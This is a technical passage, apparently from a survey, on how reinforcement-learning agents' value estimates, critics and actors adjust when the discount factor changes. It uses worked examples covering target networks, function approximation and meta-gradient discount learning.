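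### When the choices change

An agent chooses actions by comparing their values, so its behaviour can become correct long before the values do, or stay wrong while they are still converging.

In Samiei and colleagues' trap-jackpot fork, the agent can take 10 now or receive 200 after four more steps. The delayed reward is worth 200γ⁴, which is 131.2 at γ = 0.9 and 5.1 at γ = 0.4. Samiei and colleagues say the agent's preference changes at about γ = 0.5, and solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives 0.473.

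Suppose the agent has learned the correct values at 0.9 and now makes its backups at 0.4. Each state on the way to the jackpot takes 0.4 times the value its successor had before the sweep:

| Sweeps at γ = 0.4 | Jackpot option at the fork | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | At the jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131.2 | 145.8 | 162.0 | 180.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 200 |
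| 2 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 200 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 200 |

After three sweeps at the short horizon, the agent still goes for the jackpot, because 11.5 is more than 10. It changes its choice only at the fourth sweep, when its values become exactly right. Correct values spread back from the jackpot one state per sweep, reaching the fork last.

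A single sweep would be enough if the agent updated the states one at a time, starting next to the jackpot and using each new value immediately. The result also depends on the agent updating every state. If it never updated the state two steps before the jackpot, that state's value would stay at 162, the value of the option at the fork would settle at 25.9, and the agent would go for the jackpot forever.

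When γ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the jackpot option goes through the same values in reverse: 5.1, 11.5, 25.9, 58.3, 131.2. The agent now makes the right choice after one sweep. Raising γ is the fast direction here, whereas it was the slow one in the constant-reward example. The number of sweeps needed to fix a choice depends on where the competing option's value lies between the old value and the new one, and here that value, 10, is close to the bottom of the range.

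Partly updated values can also lead to a choice that is wrong under both the old and new discounts. In Samiei and colleagues' other fork, for example, the rewards are 10 on the left and 0, 50 and then −50 on the right. Left is best when γ is below 0.276 or above 0.724, and right is best in between, so an agent whose discount changes from 0.2 to 0.9 should go left before and after the change. Under the old discount, the state just after the right turn is worth 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 40. The first sweep at 0.9 therefore values the right branch at 0.9 × 40 = 36, and the agent goes right. The second sweep lowers this value to 4.5, and the agent goes left again.

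Many changes to the discount factor require no change in behaviour. Feinberg and He restate a known result that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each one. One policy can be optimal on several separate intervals, as the left branch is. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that even a problem with only two policies can have arbitrarily many such intervals, so it isn't safe to assume a single switching point.

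### Errors that don't affect choices

Suppose every value the agent has stored is too high by 50. When it compares two actions, its estimates for both are too high by 50γ_new, so the comparison comes out the same. Only errors in the differences between values can change which action it prefers.

A two-state example of Rawat's shows how much this can matter. A machine is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn half the time. Keeping a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing a machine in either state costs 0.5 and makes it good. The best policy at both 0.9 and 0.99 is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one. These are its values:

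| | Good machine | Worn machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at γ = 0.99 | 50.33 | 49.33 | 1.00 |
| Correct at γ = 0.9 | 5.34 | 4.31 | 1.03 |
| Residual after a switch from 0.99 to 0.9 | 44.99 | 45.02 | −0.03 |

The old values are about ten times too large, but the difference between them is nearly right. An agent that switched its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 would make the correct choice in both states from the first backup, although its values would take 80 sweeps to come within 0.01 of the true values.

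Errors in the differences between state values usually fade faster than an offset common to all states. Averaging a constant gives the same constant, so a sweep only multiplies a common offset by γ_new. Averaging unequal errors also brings them closer together. How much closer depends on how much the possible next states overlap, which is measured by the Dobrushin coefficient. It is 0 if the next state has the same probabilities wherever the agent is now, and 1 if some two states have no possible next state in common. Under the best policy for Rawat's machine it is 0.5, so at γ = 0.9 the difference between the two residuals shrinks to at most 45% per sweep. After ten sweeps, 35% of the common offset remains, but only 0.03% of the error in the difference.

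*Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) uses the same product, the discount times a mixing coefficient, to bound how many sweeps it takes to find a nearly optimal policy. In one of its examples, the bound is exact and does not always rise with the discount, so, as in the jackpot fork, a longer horizon doesn't always mean more sweeps to reach good choices. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) finds that, for problems with a unique optimal policy, differences can keep shrinking even at γ = 1, where a uniform error would never fade.

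Lee proves that greedy choices become optimal after a finite number of sweeps. They are optimal if every Q-value differs from its correct value plus some common constant by less than half the smallest margin between a best action and the next best. In the jackpot fork that margin is 10 − 5.12 = 4.88. The largest initial error is 133, so the simple bound of 133 × 0.4^k guarantees the right choice by the fifth sweep, though the agent needs only four. Lee also shows that mixing doesn't help if some policy would keep the agent in one of several separate regions or send it round a fixed cycle. The general guarantee for differences is then no better than γ_new per sweep.

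An offset is harmless only if it applies to all the options, and it can't apply to an action that ends the episode, because the value after the end is always zero. Suppose an agent that earns 1 per step can also stop at any time for a final reward of 15. At γ = 0.99 it should carry on, since that is worth 100, but at γ = 0.9 carrying on is worth only 10, so it should stop. After a switch from 0.99 to 0.9, the estimated value of carrying on is 10 + 90 × 0.9^k after k sweeps, which first falls below 15 at the 28th sweep. Until then the agent keeps going when it should stop, which is a worrying error for someone who lowers γ for safety.

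The other problem is that when two actions are nearly tied, the agent can take many sweeps to find the better one. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) gives a three-state example in which the agent chooses between a single payment and a stream of 1 per step that starts one step later. At γ = 0.9 the stream is worth 9. If the single payment is 8.9996, an agent that starts with all its values at zero makes the wrong choice for about 95 sweeps, and this number grows without limit as the payment approaches 9. The wrong choice loses very little value under the new discount, but the agent's behaviour may still differ a lot in ways that the reward doesn't measure.

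### Longer returns fade the old values faster

An n-step return weights the stored values by only γ_newⁿ. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) gives γⁿ as the factor by which such a backup shrinks the largest error. In the jackpot fork, two-step backups at γ = 0.4 lower the far option's value from 131.2 to 25.9 and then to 5.1, while a single four-step backup corrects it.

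TD(λ), a common variant, blends returns of all lengths, with weights that fall by a factor λ for each extra step. It multiplies the error by γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). This table applies these factors to the constant-reward example, with an initial gap of 90 and a tolerance of 1:

| Kind of target | Residual left per sweep at 0.9 | Sweeps | Residual left per sweep at 0.99 | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
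| One-step | 90% | 43 | 99% | 448 |
| Ten-step | 35% | 5 | 90% | 45 |
| Blend with λ = 0.95 | 31% | 4 | 83% | 25 |
| Full observed return | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Recomputing full returns with γ_new removes the old values all at once, but not the old behaviour. If the agent collected the data while following its long-horizon policy, the returns correctly measure what that policy is worth under the new discount. The agent still has to compare that policy with the alternatives and change its actions.

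Noise is the price of longer returns. Kearns and Singh (2000), in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, analysed an agent that collects a batch of fresh trajectories from every state before each sweep. With high probability, the largest error after a sweep is at most

γⁿ × (previous error) + ε (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the sampling error in the average reward at each step, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. The first term is what remains of the old values, and the second grows with n. For γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and 3,000 trajectories per state, the bound levels off at 0.48 with one-step backups and at 0.68 with ten-step backups, but it levels off much sooner with ten-step backups. In a simulation with five states arranged in a ring, longer backups did learn faster at first and ended up with larger errors.

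Kearns and Singh conclude that an agent should begin with long returns and shorten them as its estimates improve. The same reasoning applies after a change of discount, which makes the stored values wrong. Temporarily lengthening the returns would remove most of the old values, and shortening them again would bring the noise back down.

### A discount that keeps changing

Under a schedule, the agent may still be correcting for one change when the next arrives. Let γ_t be the discount for sweep t, U_t the correct values under it, and e_t the residual after that sweep. For a fixed policy,

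e_t = γ_t P (e_{t−1} + U_{t−1} − U_t)

The original error now shrinks by the product γ₁γ₂γ₃… instead of a power of a single discount. Each change in the discount also adds a drift term, U_{t−1} − U_t, which the gap bound limits to R_max times the change in the effective horizon. Later sweeps shrink these drift terms too, but further changes in the discount add new ones.

The product of the discounts may not go to zero even if every discount is below 1. If γ_t = 1 − 1/t² from the second sweep on, the product tends to one half, so a uniform initial error never falls below half its original size. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, address the same issue when the discount varies from step to step within a task. They require the product of successive discounts to tend to zero. With that condition and a limit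 on the total weight of all future rewards, they can allow some discounts above 1.

Drift can keep the values wrong even after the original error has gone. If the constant-reward agent uses γ_t = 1 − 1/t, the first sweep has γ = 0 and erases the agent's stored values. The effective horizon then grows by one step per sweep. The correct value at sweep t is t, but the agent's estimate is (t + 1)/2, so at sweep 100 the estimate is 50.5 instead of 100. It never catches up, because each sweep builds on values that suit a shorter horizon.

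To avoid this, the schedule has to slow down as the horizon grows. If the correct values move by at most d per sweep, the error settles at no more than γd/(1 − γ), which is about d times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 requires a d of about 0.01. With a reward of 1 per step, the horizon can then grow by one step every hundred sweeps.

If the discount keeps changing, the values may never settle. *Set-based value operators for non-stationary Markovian environments* (2022) studies backups in which the problem's costs and transition probabilities change at every sweep, and shows that the values approach a set that may contain more than one point. A changing discount has a similar effect. If γ alternates between 0.9 and 0.99 on successive sweeps, the constant-reward agent's estimate eventually alternates between 17.4 and 18.3, although the correct values for those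 discounts are 10 and 100.

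## The case that old values linger: function approximation and limited updates

Agents with neural networks break the assumptions behind the proof that old values fade. They take small steps towards targets that lag behind, share weights across many states, and may train on data that leaves some states out. Most of these differences only slow the decay of old values, but a few can stop it.

When γ drops from 0.99 to 0.9, the correct value for the constant-reward agent falls from 100 to 10. Exact backups bring its estimate to within 1 of the new value in 43 sweeps.

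### Small steps and delayed targets

With a step size of 0.1, TD learning needs 448 updates instead of 43 backups. A backup removes a tenth of the remaining error, and each TD update moves the estimate only a tenth of that distance, which removes 1% of the error.

In a neural network, the effective step size at a state is the learning rate times the squared length of the value's gradient with respect to the weights. If this is 0.01, the number of updates needed rises to about 4,500. A state that appears in only one update out of a hundred needs a hundred times as many total updates, unless updates to other states happen to move its value in the right direction.

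More updates solve this problem if the network can still learn at a normal pace. Training runs often make millions of updates, so small steps alone can't preserve old values for long. Small steps matter most when someone changes γ near the end of training or retrains a critic only briefly.

A target network adds a longer delay. If the training program copies the critic into the target network every 10,000 updates, the bootstrapped part of the target stays fixed between copies. The critic can therefore complete only one backup per copy, however well it fits its targets. After 50,000 updates it has completed five backups, and its estimate is 10 + 90 × 0.9⁵, or about 63. It needs 430,000 updates to come within 1 of the correct value.

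Even this assumes that the critic fits each target perfectly. In practice, it takes only a limited number of steps towards each fixed target, which *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) calls partially fitted policy evaluation. If the critic covers half the distance to each target, its estimate is still about 80 after 50,000 updates.

Many actor-critic systems blend the target network slowly towards the critic instead:

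target weights ← τ × critic weights + (1 − τ) × target weights

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) uses τ = 0.005 by default. At this rate, a target network would follow a stationary critic with a time constant of 200 updates, the time it takes the gap between them to fall to 37% of its initial size. But after a change of discount, the critic moves too, and it bootstraps from the target network. Even a critic that fits its targets instantly is therefore closer to the correct value than the target network by only a tenth of the target network's remaining error. Each update removes 0.05% of that error, which gives a time constant of about 2,000 updates. The estimate comes within 1 of the correct value after about 9,000 updates.

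Tuning τ for ordinary performance gives little information about this delay. The same paper reports that changing τ by a factor of ten from its best value worsened data efficiency by only 19%, but in the constant-reward example, lowering τ tenfold makes the old values last ten times as long.

A lagging target network does more harm when the correct value first moves one way and then the other. In Samiei and colleagues' fork, for example, the first backup after the discount factor changes from 0.2 to 0.9 leads the agent to the wrong branch, and the second corrects this. If the critic were copied to the target network every 10,000 updates, the agent would prefer the wrong branch for about that long. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a lagging target can push updates in the wrong direction in such cases, and its remedy prioritizes updates on which the critic and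 the target network agree.

All of these delays end eventually if the target network keeps moving. For a fixed policy and a critic that is linear in its weights, *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) proves that TD learning with a slowly averaged target converges, and it bounds the error of periodic copying after a finite number of samples. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that if the target is completely frozen, the combined error in the critic and the target cannot converge exponentially. With a frozen target, the critic in the constant-reward example would go to 91 and stay there.

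Someone who changes the discount could also copy more often for a while. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) suggests copying as soon as the critic fits its current target accurately enough, instead of after a fixed number of updates. This would help a lot when the critic reaches that accuracy long before the next scheduled copy.

### States and actions that the new data leaves out

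More updates don't correct old values if they never change the weights that encode them. A linear critic, for example, multiplies each feature of a state by a weight and adds the results. State A has features (1, 0) and state B has (0.5, 0.5). Under γ = 0.99, the critic has learned the weights (100, 100), so it values both states at 100. After γ changes to 0.9, the agent trains only on A, which always leads back to A.

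TD learning changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so only the first weight moves. It falls to 10, which is correct for A. The value of B falls with it to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 and stops there, because A's TD error is then zero. Half of B's original residual remains however long training continues.

Sharing weights helped here because a table would have left B at 100, but it doesn't always help. If B had features (2, −1), its value would also start at 100, but training on A would take it to −80, past the correct value of 10.

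Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) prove in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that if a critic's pattern of generalization stays fixed, the value of a state outside the training data changes only in response to TD errors at states in the data. When those errors reach zero, every value stops changing, whatever the values outside the data are at that point.

The stale value can also distort the values of states the agent does train on. Suppose A now leads to B one time in ten and back to A otherwise, while B keeps its original features and the agent still doesn't train on it. A's target then includes B's value, so A settles at 37.9 instead of 10, permanently keeping almost a third of its old residual, and B settles at 69.

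Q-learning is especially prone to keeping old values because its target takes the maximum over next actions. For example, the constant-reward agent might have two actions, a and b, with identical effects, and store their values in a table. Both values start at 100. If the new data contains only a, the target for a is 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, because the maximum is still b's value of 100. The value of a therefore falls to 91 and stays there, as it would with a frozen target network. If b instead makes up 1% of the data, the maximum falls by about one backup for each update to b, so with a step size of 1 the agent needs about 4,300 updates in all.

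*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) proves that when Q-values are stored in a table and the learning rate is small enough, the average update is a contraction if every state-action pair appears in the data. If any pair is missing, the largest error still can't grow, but it isn't guaranteed to shrink.

The obvious remedy is broader data, which may require no new collection if the agent has kept its replay buffer. Another is to keep unsupported actions out of the maximum. Achiam and colleagues describe a method, BCQ, that does this by leaving missing state-action pairs out of the backup. In the example with actions a and b, BCQ would let the value of action a fall all the way to 10.

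These numbers are exact for tables and linear critics. For deep networks, we can only infer a similar result, which could be better or worse. According to Achiam and colleagues, a network that generalizes weakly keeps the values of missing state-action pairs near their starting point. A network that generalizes too strongly changes them a lot, and a small overestimate can then raise the targets, which raise the estimates further, until the values diverge.

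### Values that are too high and values that are too low

An agent that collects its own data tends to try actions it overvalues, and the results correct its estimates. It avoids actions it undervalues, so its estimates of them can stay wrong indefinitely. Lowering γ leaves old values too high if rewards are positive and too low if they are negative.

Suppose that in each episode the agent chooses between two very long paths. The steady path pays 1 per step. The delayed path pays nothing for 20 steps and then 2 per step. In a second version of the task, the same amounts are costs:

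| Version | γ | Steady path | Delayed path | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.99 | 100 | 163.6 | Delayed |
| Rewards | 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 | Steady |
| Costs | 0.99 | −100 | −163.6 | Steady |
| Costs | 0.9 | −10 | −2.4 | Delayed |

In the version with rewards, the agent keeps taking the delayed path after γ drops to 0.9, and its estimate for that path falls. Once this estimate is below 100, the agent tries the steady path, and its estimate for the steady path starts to fall too. The agent may switch between the two for a while, but it eventually settles on the steady path, which is the correct choice at γ = 0.9.

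In the version with costs, the agent keeps taking the steady path, and its estimate for that path rises from −100 to −10. Its estimate for the delayed path stays at −163.6, although the correct value is now −2.4, so the agent never tries that path. It keeps avoiding a distant cost that it should hardly care about under the new discount. A designer might be glad of that, but the agent's behaviour still depends on a horizon the designer has abandoned.

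Raising γ has the opposite effect, because with positive rewards the old values are then too low. An agent that moves from 0.9 to 0.99 in the version with rewards would stay on the steady path and never find out that the delayed one is worth 163.6. This may partly explain why three of François-Lavet and colleagues' Seaquest runs got stuck as the discount rose, although they did not test this. They do note that errors can be useful when the errors make an agent explore more, as the old values do when γ falls and rewards are positive.

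Random exploration also corrects low estimates, as long as the neglected option is easy to reach. If the agent picks randomly between two actions 5% of the time, it tries the neglected option about once in 40 episodes. If reaching that option takes five such choices in a row, the agent gets there about once in 100 million episodes.

With a fixed dataset, values that are too high cause trouble because the agent can't test them and the maximum in Q-learning keeps selecting them. Values that are too low mostly drop out of the maximum. Retraining a critic at a lower discount on stored data with positive rewards is therefore risky unless the data covers the actions well.

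This asymmetry is inferred from how agents choose actions and build their targets. A direct test would be to run the same task once with positive rewards and once with negative rewards, lowering the discount factor partway through both runs.

### Errors that fade slowly when states share weights

Even if the data covers every state, some patterns of error last much longer than others. Lyle and colleagues worked out the rates for TD learning with a table, a fixed policy and very small steps. They looked at patterns that the transition matrix P only rescales, by a factor μ. Such a pattern decays as

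exp(−t(1 − γμ))

where t is the number of updates times the step size.

| Pattern of error | μ | Decay rate at γ = 0.9 | Decay rate at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every state | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Averages to zero over next states | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes sign at every step | −1 | 1.9 | 1.99 |

The constant-reward agent's residual consists entirely of the slowest-decaying pattern, an equal error in every state. This constant pattern is usually the last to disappear in other problems too. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) proves that, under some conditions on P and for almost every starting point, the remaining error lines up with the constant pattern before it vanishes.

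Slow errors are also hard to notice during training. At γ = 0.9, a uniform value error of 90 produces a TD error of only 9, whereas a value error of 90 that changes sign at every step produces one of 171. A critic can therefore have a fairly low training loss even though its values are still far too high.

In a table, the slowest error is mostly harmless, since a common offset rarely changes which action looks best. A network can reverse this. Achiam and colleagues show that, for small steps, a deep Q-learning update changes the values approximately as follows:

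Q ← Q + ηKD(target − Q)

Here η is the learning rate, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are each state-action pair's share of the data. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much an update at one pair changes the value of another. Each entry of K is the dot product of the two values' gradients with respect to the weights.

For a fixed policy, the difference between the target and the current value is −(I − γ_new P) times the residual e. One update therefore gives

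e ← [I − ηKD(I − γ_new P)] e

If ηKD is the identity matrix, this update reduces to the exact backup, e ← γ_new P e. Otherwise, an error can persist because bootstrapping nearly reproduces it, because it occurs in states that are rare in the data, or because its pattern across states is hard for the network to change.

A two-state example shows the effect of the network. Suppose the states are equally common, each leads to either state with equal probability, and their gradients have length 1 and a dot product of κ. At γ = 0.9, leaving out a factor common to both rates, the offset decays at a rate of 0.1(1 + κ) and the difference between the two residuals at a rate of 1 − κ. With κ = 0, as in a table, these rates are 0.1 and 1. With κ = 0.9, they are 0.19 and 0.1, so the difference now decays more slowly. A network that treats two states as nearly the same can therefore get their general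 level right long before it corrects the difference between them, and the agent's choices depend on that difference.

### When a linear critic forgets its starting point

There is a good reply to much of this for linear critics that learn from the current policy's own data. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the policy is fixed, that the data follows its long-run distribution of states, and that no feature is redundant. If the updates contain no noise and the step size is (1 − γ)/4, the squared distance between the weights after T updates and their final values is at most

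exp(−(1 − γ)²ωT/4) × (initial squared distance)

The final weights don't depend on the starting ones, so the critic eventually loses what it learned under γ_old. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, ω, is close to zero when some combination of features rarely appears in the data.

If the weights start at a distance of 90 from their final values and γ_new is 0.9, this bound guarantees a distance below 1 after about 36,000 updates when ω is 0.1, and after about 3.6 million when ω is 0.001. At γ_new = 0.99, both update counts are a hundred times larger. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual learning may be much faster. With noisy data and a constant step size, the weights approach their final values exponentially but then keep fluctuating around them.

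Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features*, dropped the assumption that no feature is redundant. They proved that the weights approach a bounded set of solutions, all of which give the same values on essentially every state that the policy keeps visiting. In the noise-free version, the solution the weights reach depends on where they started.

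Old-horizon values can disappear from a critic's estimates but still affect its weights. Suppose every state in training has the features (1, 1), so both weights always change by the same amount. Critics that start with weights (100, 0) and (50, 50) both value every training state at 100. After training at γ = 0.9, their weights are (55, −45) and (5, 5), and both value those states at 10. But the first critic values a new state with features (1, 0) at 55, while the second values it at 5.

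These guarantees don't extend to data from other policies, where errors can grow as well as persist. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) studies Q-learning on a fixed dataset, using the kernel to measure how strongly an update at one state-action pair affects another. For very small steps, and once the kernel and the preferred actions have settled, the TD errors diverge if and only if the matrix

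γG(X\*, X) − G(X, X)

has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. G(X, X) holds the kernel's links among the pairs in the data, and G(X\*, X) holds the links between those pairs and the next pairs that the targets use.

With a single transition, if a state-action pair's link to itself is 1 and its link to the next pair is 1.05, the growth rate is 1.05γ − 1. This is positive at γ = 0.99 and negative at γ = 0.9, so lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 makes a diverging critic converge. At γ = 0 there is no bootstrapping, so this kind of divergence can't happen.

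### Features learned at another discount

The kernel of a real network changes during training, so what it learned under γ_old also affects how it generalizes afterwards. Lyle and colleagues tested this in DQN agents that played Atari games. They updated the networks on one transition at a time and measured how much each update changed the values of other states. In games with frequent rewards, an update on one state affected others less in trained networks than in freshly initialized ones, so the trained networks behaved more like tables. In games where the agent found no reward, the networks kept generalizing broadly.

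One can infer that if γ changes late in training on a game with frequent rewards, states outside the new data will receive less correction than a fresh network would give them. In a separate experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on an ordinary value function. Even after the second stage, the networks interpolated badly between the training states. The early targets were artificial, not values learned with another discount factor, but the experiment shows that a network can fit new targets and still generalize in a way that reflects the old ones.

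Features may also carry over well. Lyle and Rowland analysed a network that makes a very large number of value predictions from shared features, with fixed random weights in its output layer. Over time, the features come to reflect the leading eigenvectors of P, which describe how states connect and don't depend on the discount. Changing γ alters how fast this happens but not which eigenvectors the features reflect. This supports the head-start view, though only in an idealized network. When the output weights were also trained, the features first resembled smooth eigenvectors and later moved towards rapidly varying ones.

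With a finite network, the discount seems to affect how useful the features are. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and measured their total undiscounted reward. The best discount for the critic was always below 1, and a discount of exactly 1 usually hurt performance. A lower discount helps partly because it makes the critic's targets less noisy. But when they changed the training method to reduce this effect, they found evidence that a critic with a discount below 1 also learns good features more easily.

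*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) studies value heads that share features but use different discounts. In its simplified model, the head with the longest horizon dominates the changes to the features because its values are much larger. With the settings from the paper's Atari experiments, a head at γ = 0.99 affects the features 11.6 times as strongly as one at γ = 0.9. This suggests that a critic trained at 0.99 has features that strongly reflect the long horizon. It also suggests that after a drop to 0.9, once the values have settled near their new level, the same learning rate would correct the features 11.6 times more slowly.

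Their own system avoids the problem by training four separate networks with discounts from 0.75 to 0.99. Each network passes its features to the one with the next longer horizon, but learning in the longer-horizon network can't change them. Across 57 Atari games, the system's average score over training was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The score fell by 0.07 when the longer-horizon networks could change the features they received, and by 0.065 when all four discounts were set to 0.99. None of the networks changed its discount during training, so this is only indirect evidence about a switch. It suggests that short-horizon features suit a long-horizon critic better when long-horizon learning hasn't changed them.

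A lower discount also makes the critic easier to train in one respect, because its targets move less when distant value estimates change. Che and colleagues calculate that a change in a value estimate 32 steps away has an effect on the current target that is 21.1 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at 0.99. Consistent with this, they found that in all 64 pairs of runs, the targets of the networks that supplied features drifted less with mixed discounts than when every discount was 0.99.

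### Why the actor can lag behind the critic

In most actor-critic systems, a change in the discount affects the actor only through the critic. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the actor learns from advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted, and in its simplest form it is the TD error. Right after the constant-reward agent switches to γ = 0.9, this equals 1 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −9 for every action. Because the advantage is the same for every action, it has no effect on the actor on average and only adds noise. The actor's behaviour doesn't change much until the critic has updated the differences between actions, which may happen slowly with a network.

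A confident actor adds a further delay. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions with probability p, and the other action is now better by a fixed amount. With the standard softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability, the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Even if the critic is perfect from the beginning, an actor that starts at 99% takes about eight times as long to reach even odds as one that starts at 90%.

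In *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023) analyze how errors build up when an agent starts from a trained policy and keeps learning. Their critic is linear and uses m-step returns. They divide the error that the critic causes in the actor's gradient into sampling noise and error from the critic's limited number of backups. Old-horizon values would enter through the limited backups, with a weight of γ_new^m in each update, so longer returns would help the actor as well as the critic. Inaccuracies in the critic limit how far additional actor steps can reduce the actor's error.

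If the errors average out to zero and the starting policy is close enough to the best one, the policy improves very quickly. The gap between its value and the best possible one is at most a constant times the previous gap raised to a power between 1 and 2. With a constant of 1 and a power of 1.5, a gap of 0.01 falls to at most 0.001 and then to at most about 0.00003. But Wang and colleagues prove that if the errors are biased, the gap can stay above zero even when the starting policy is good.

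The theory assumes a fixed discount, so applying it to a change of discount is an inference. Stale values cause bias for as long as they last. If a very different policy is best under the new discount, the old policy may be too far from it for the fast improvement to apply.

Some algorithms are also designed to keep the actor's updates small. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) rests on a guarantee that a new policy's performance is at least an estimate minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², which falls from 9,900 at γ = 0.99 to 90 at γ = 0.9, so in theory the actor can safely take larger steps after γ is lowered. PPO replaces this penalty with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in each round of data. That proportion doesn't depend on γ, so a PPO actor doesn't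 automatically take larger steps when the horizon gets shorter.

Limits of this kind move with the policy, so they only slow the actor's changes, but a penalty for leaving a fixed old policy can preserve the old behaviour permanently. Suppose the actor maximizes its expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the old policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a single state, the best new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

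If the old policy picks one action 99% of the time but the other action is now better by 1, the actor will still pick the old action 93% of the time when β is 0.5. More updates, broader data or a perfect critic would not change this. To get the actor to pick the better action more than half the time, the designer has to lower β to about 0.2 or replace the old policy in the penalty with one that suits the new discount.

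## Can a critic keep up with a moving discount? Evidence from meta-learning

The calculations so far mostly change γ once and then give the critic enough updates to converge. Some agents adjust γ throughout training, so their critics never have a fixed discount to converge under. These agents use a meta-gradient, the gradient of later performance with respect to a training setting. Researchers have compared them with fixed-discount agents on dozens of tasks, and one comparison comes close to testing whether a deep network retains values learned at the old horizon.

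### How an agent adjusts its own discount

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that repeats three steps. It starts by updating its weights θ on some experience τ, using the current discount:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, γ)

Here f is an ordinary actor-critic update, which depends on γ because it uses discounted returns. The agent then measures how well the updated weights do on different experience τ′, with a loss J′ that uses a fixed reference discount γ′. If γ′ could move too, the agent could improve its score just by changing the yardstick. Finally, the agent works out how a slightly different γ would have changed the updated weights, and through them the loss, and adjusts γ to lower the loss:

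Δγ = −β (∂J′/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂γ)

where β is the step size for γ. For an actor-critic agent, J′ falls when the updated policy gives more probability to actions that turned out better than the critic predicted, with returns discounted at γ′.

Suppose the constant-reward agent only predicts values and has learned the correct value of 10 at γ = 0.9. The reference is γ′ = 0.99, and the TD step size is 0.1. Raising γ by 0.01 would raise the learning target by 0.1 and the updated estimate by 0.01. Compared with a full observed return of 100, the estimate is 90 too low, so the agent raises γ. Compared with a one-step return of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, the estimate appears only 0.9 too low. The update to γ is a hundred times smaller because the one-step return relies on a value learned at γ = 0.9.

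In principle, ∂θ′/∂γ should include the effect of γ on all earlier updates. Xu and colleagues approximate this with a running trace, but in their Atari experiments they set its decay factor to zero, which keeps only the effect of the latest update. The agent therefore adjusts γ without accounting for the critic errors that a change of discount can cause, which can take thousands of updates to correct.

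### Scores with and without the discount as an input

Xu and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each, building on IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience with many copies of the policy in parallel. They reported the median score over games, scaled so that random play is 0% and human performance is 100%. Test episodes began either from positions in human play ("human starts") or after a random number of idle moves ("no-op starts").

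| Agent | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| Learned γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| Learned γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

The discount in each column heading is γ for the fixed agent and γ′ for the others. In the last row, the agent also learned λ, which controls how it blends returns of different lengths.

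A better fixed discount is enough to get much of the improvement over 0.99. From human starts, agents with fixed discounts of 0.995 and 0.998 scored 211.9% and 208.5%, while the agent fixed at 0.999 scored only 114.9%. The fairest comparison is therefore with the agent fixed at 0.995. The agent that learned γ scored 56 points higher than this one from human starts and 18 points higher from no-op starts.

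Xu and colleagues warned that after γ changes, the value function "may be approximating old returns" and the policy may be too specialized to the old discount. They therefore helped these agents follow the discount by giving γ to the critic and the actor as an extra input, which is called discount conditioning. The critic can then learn different values for the same state under different discounts.

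From human starts with γ′ = 0.995, an agent that learned γ without this input had a median score of 183%, compared with 267.9% for the agent with the input. It also did worse than the agent with a fixed discount, which scored 211.9%.

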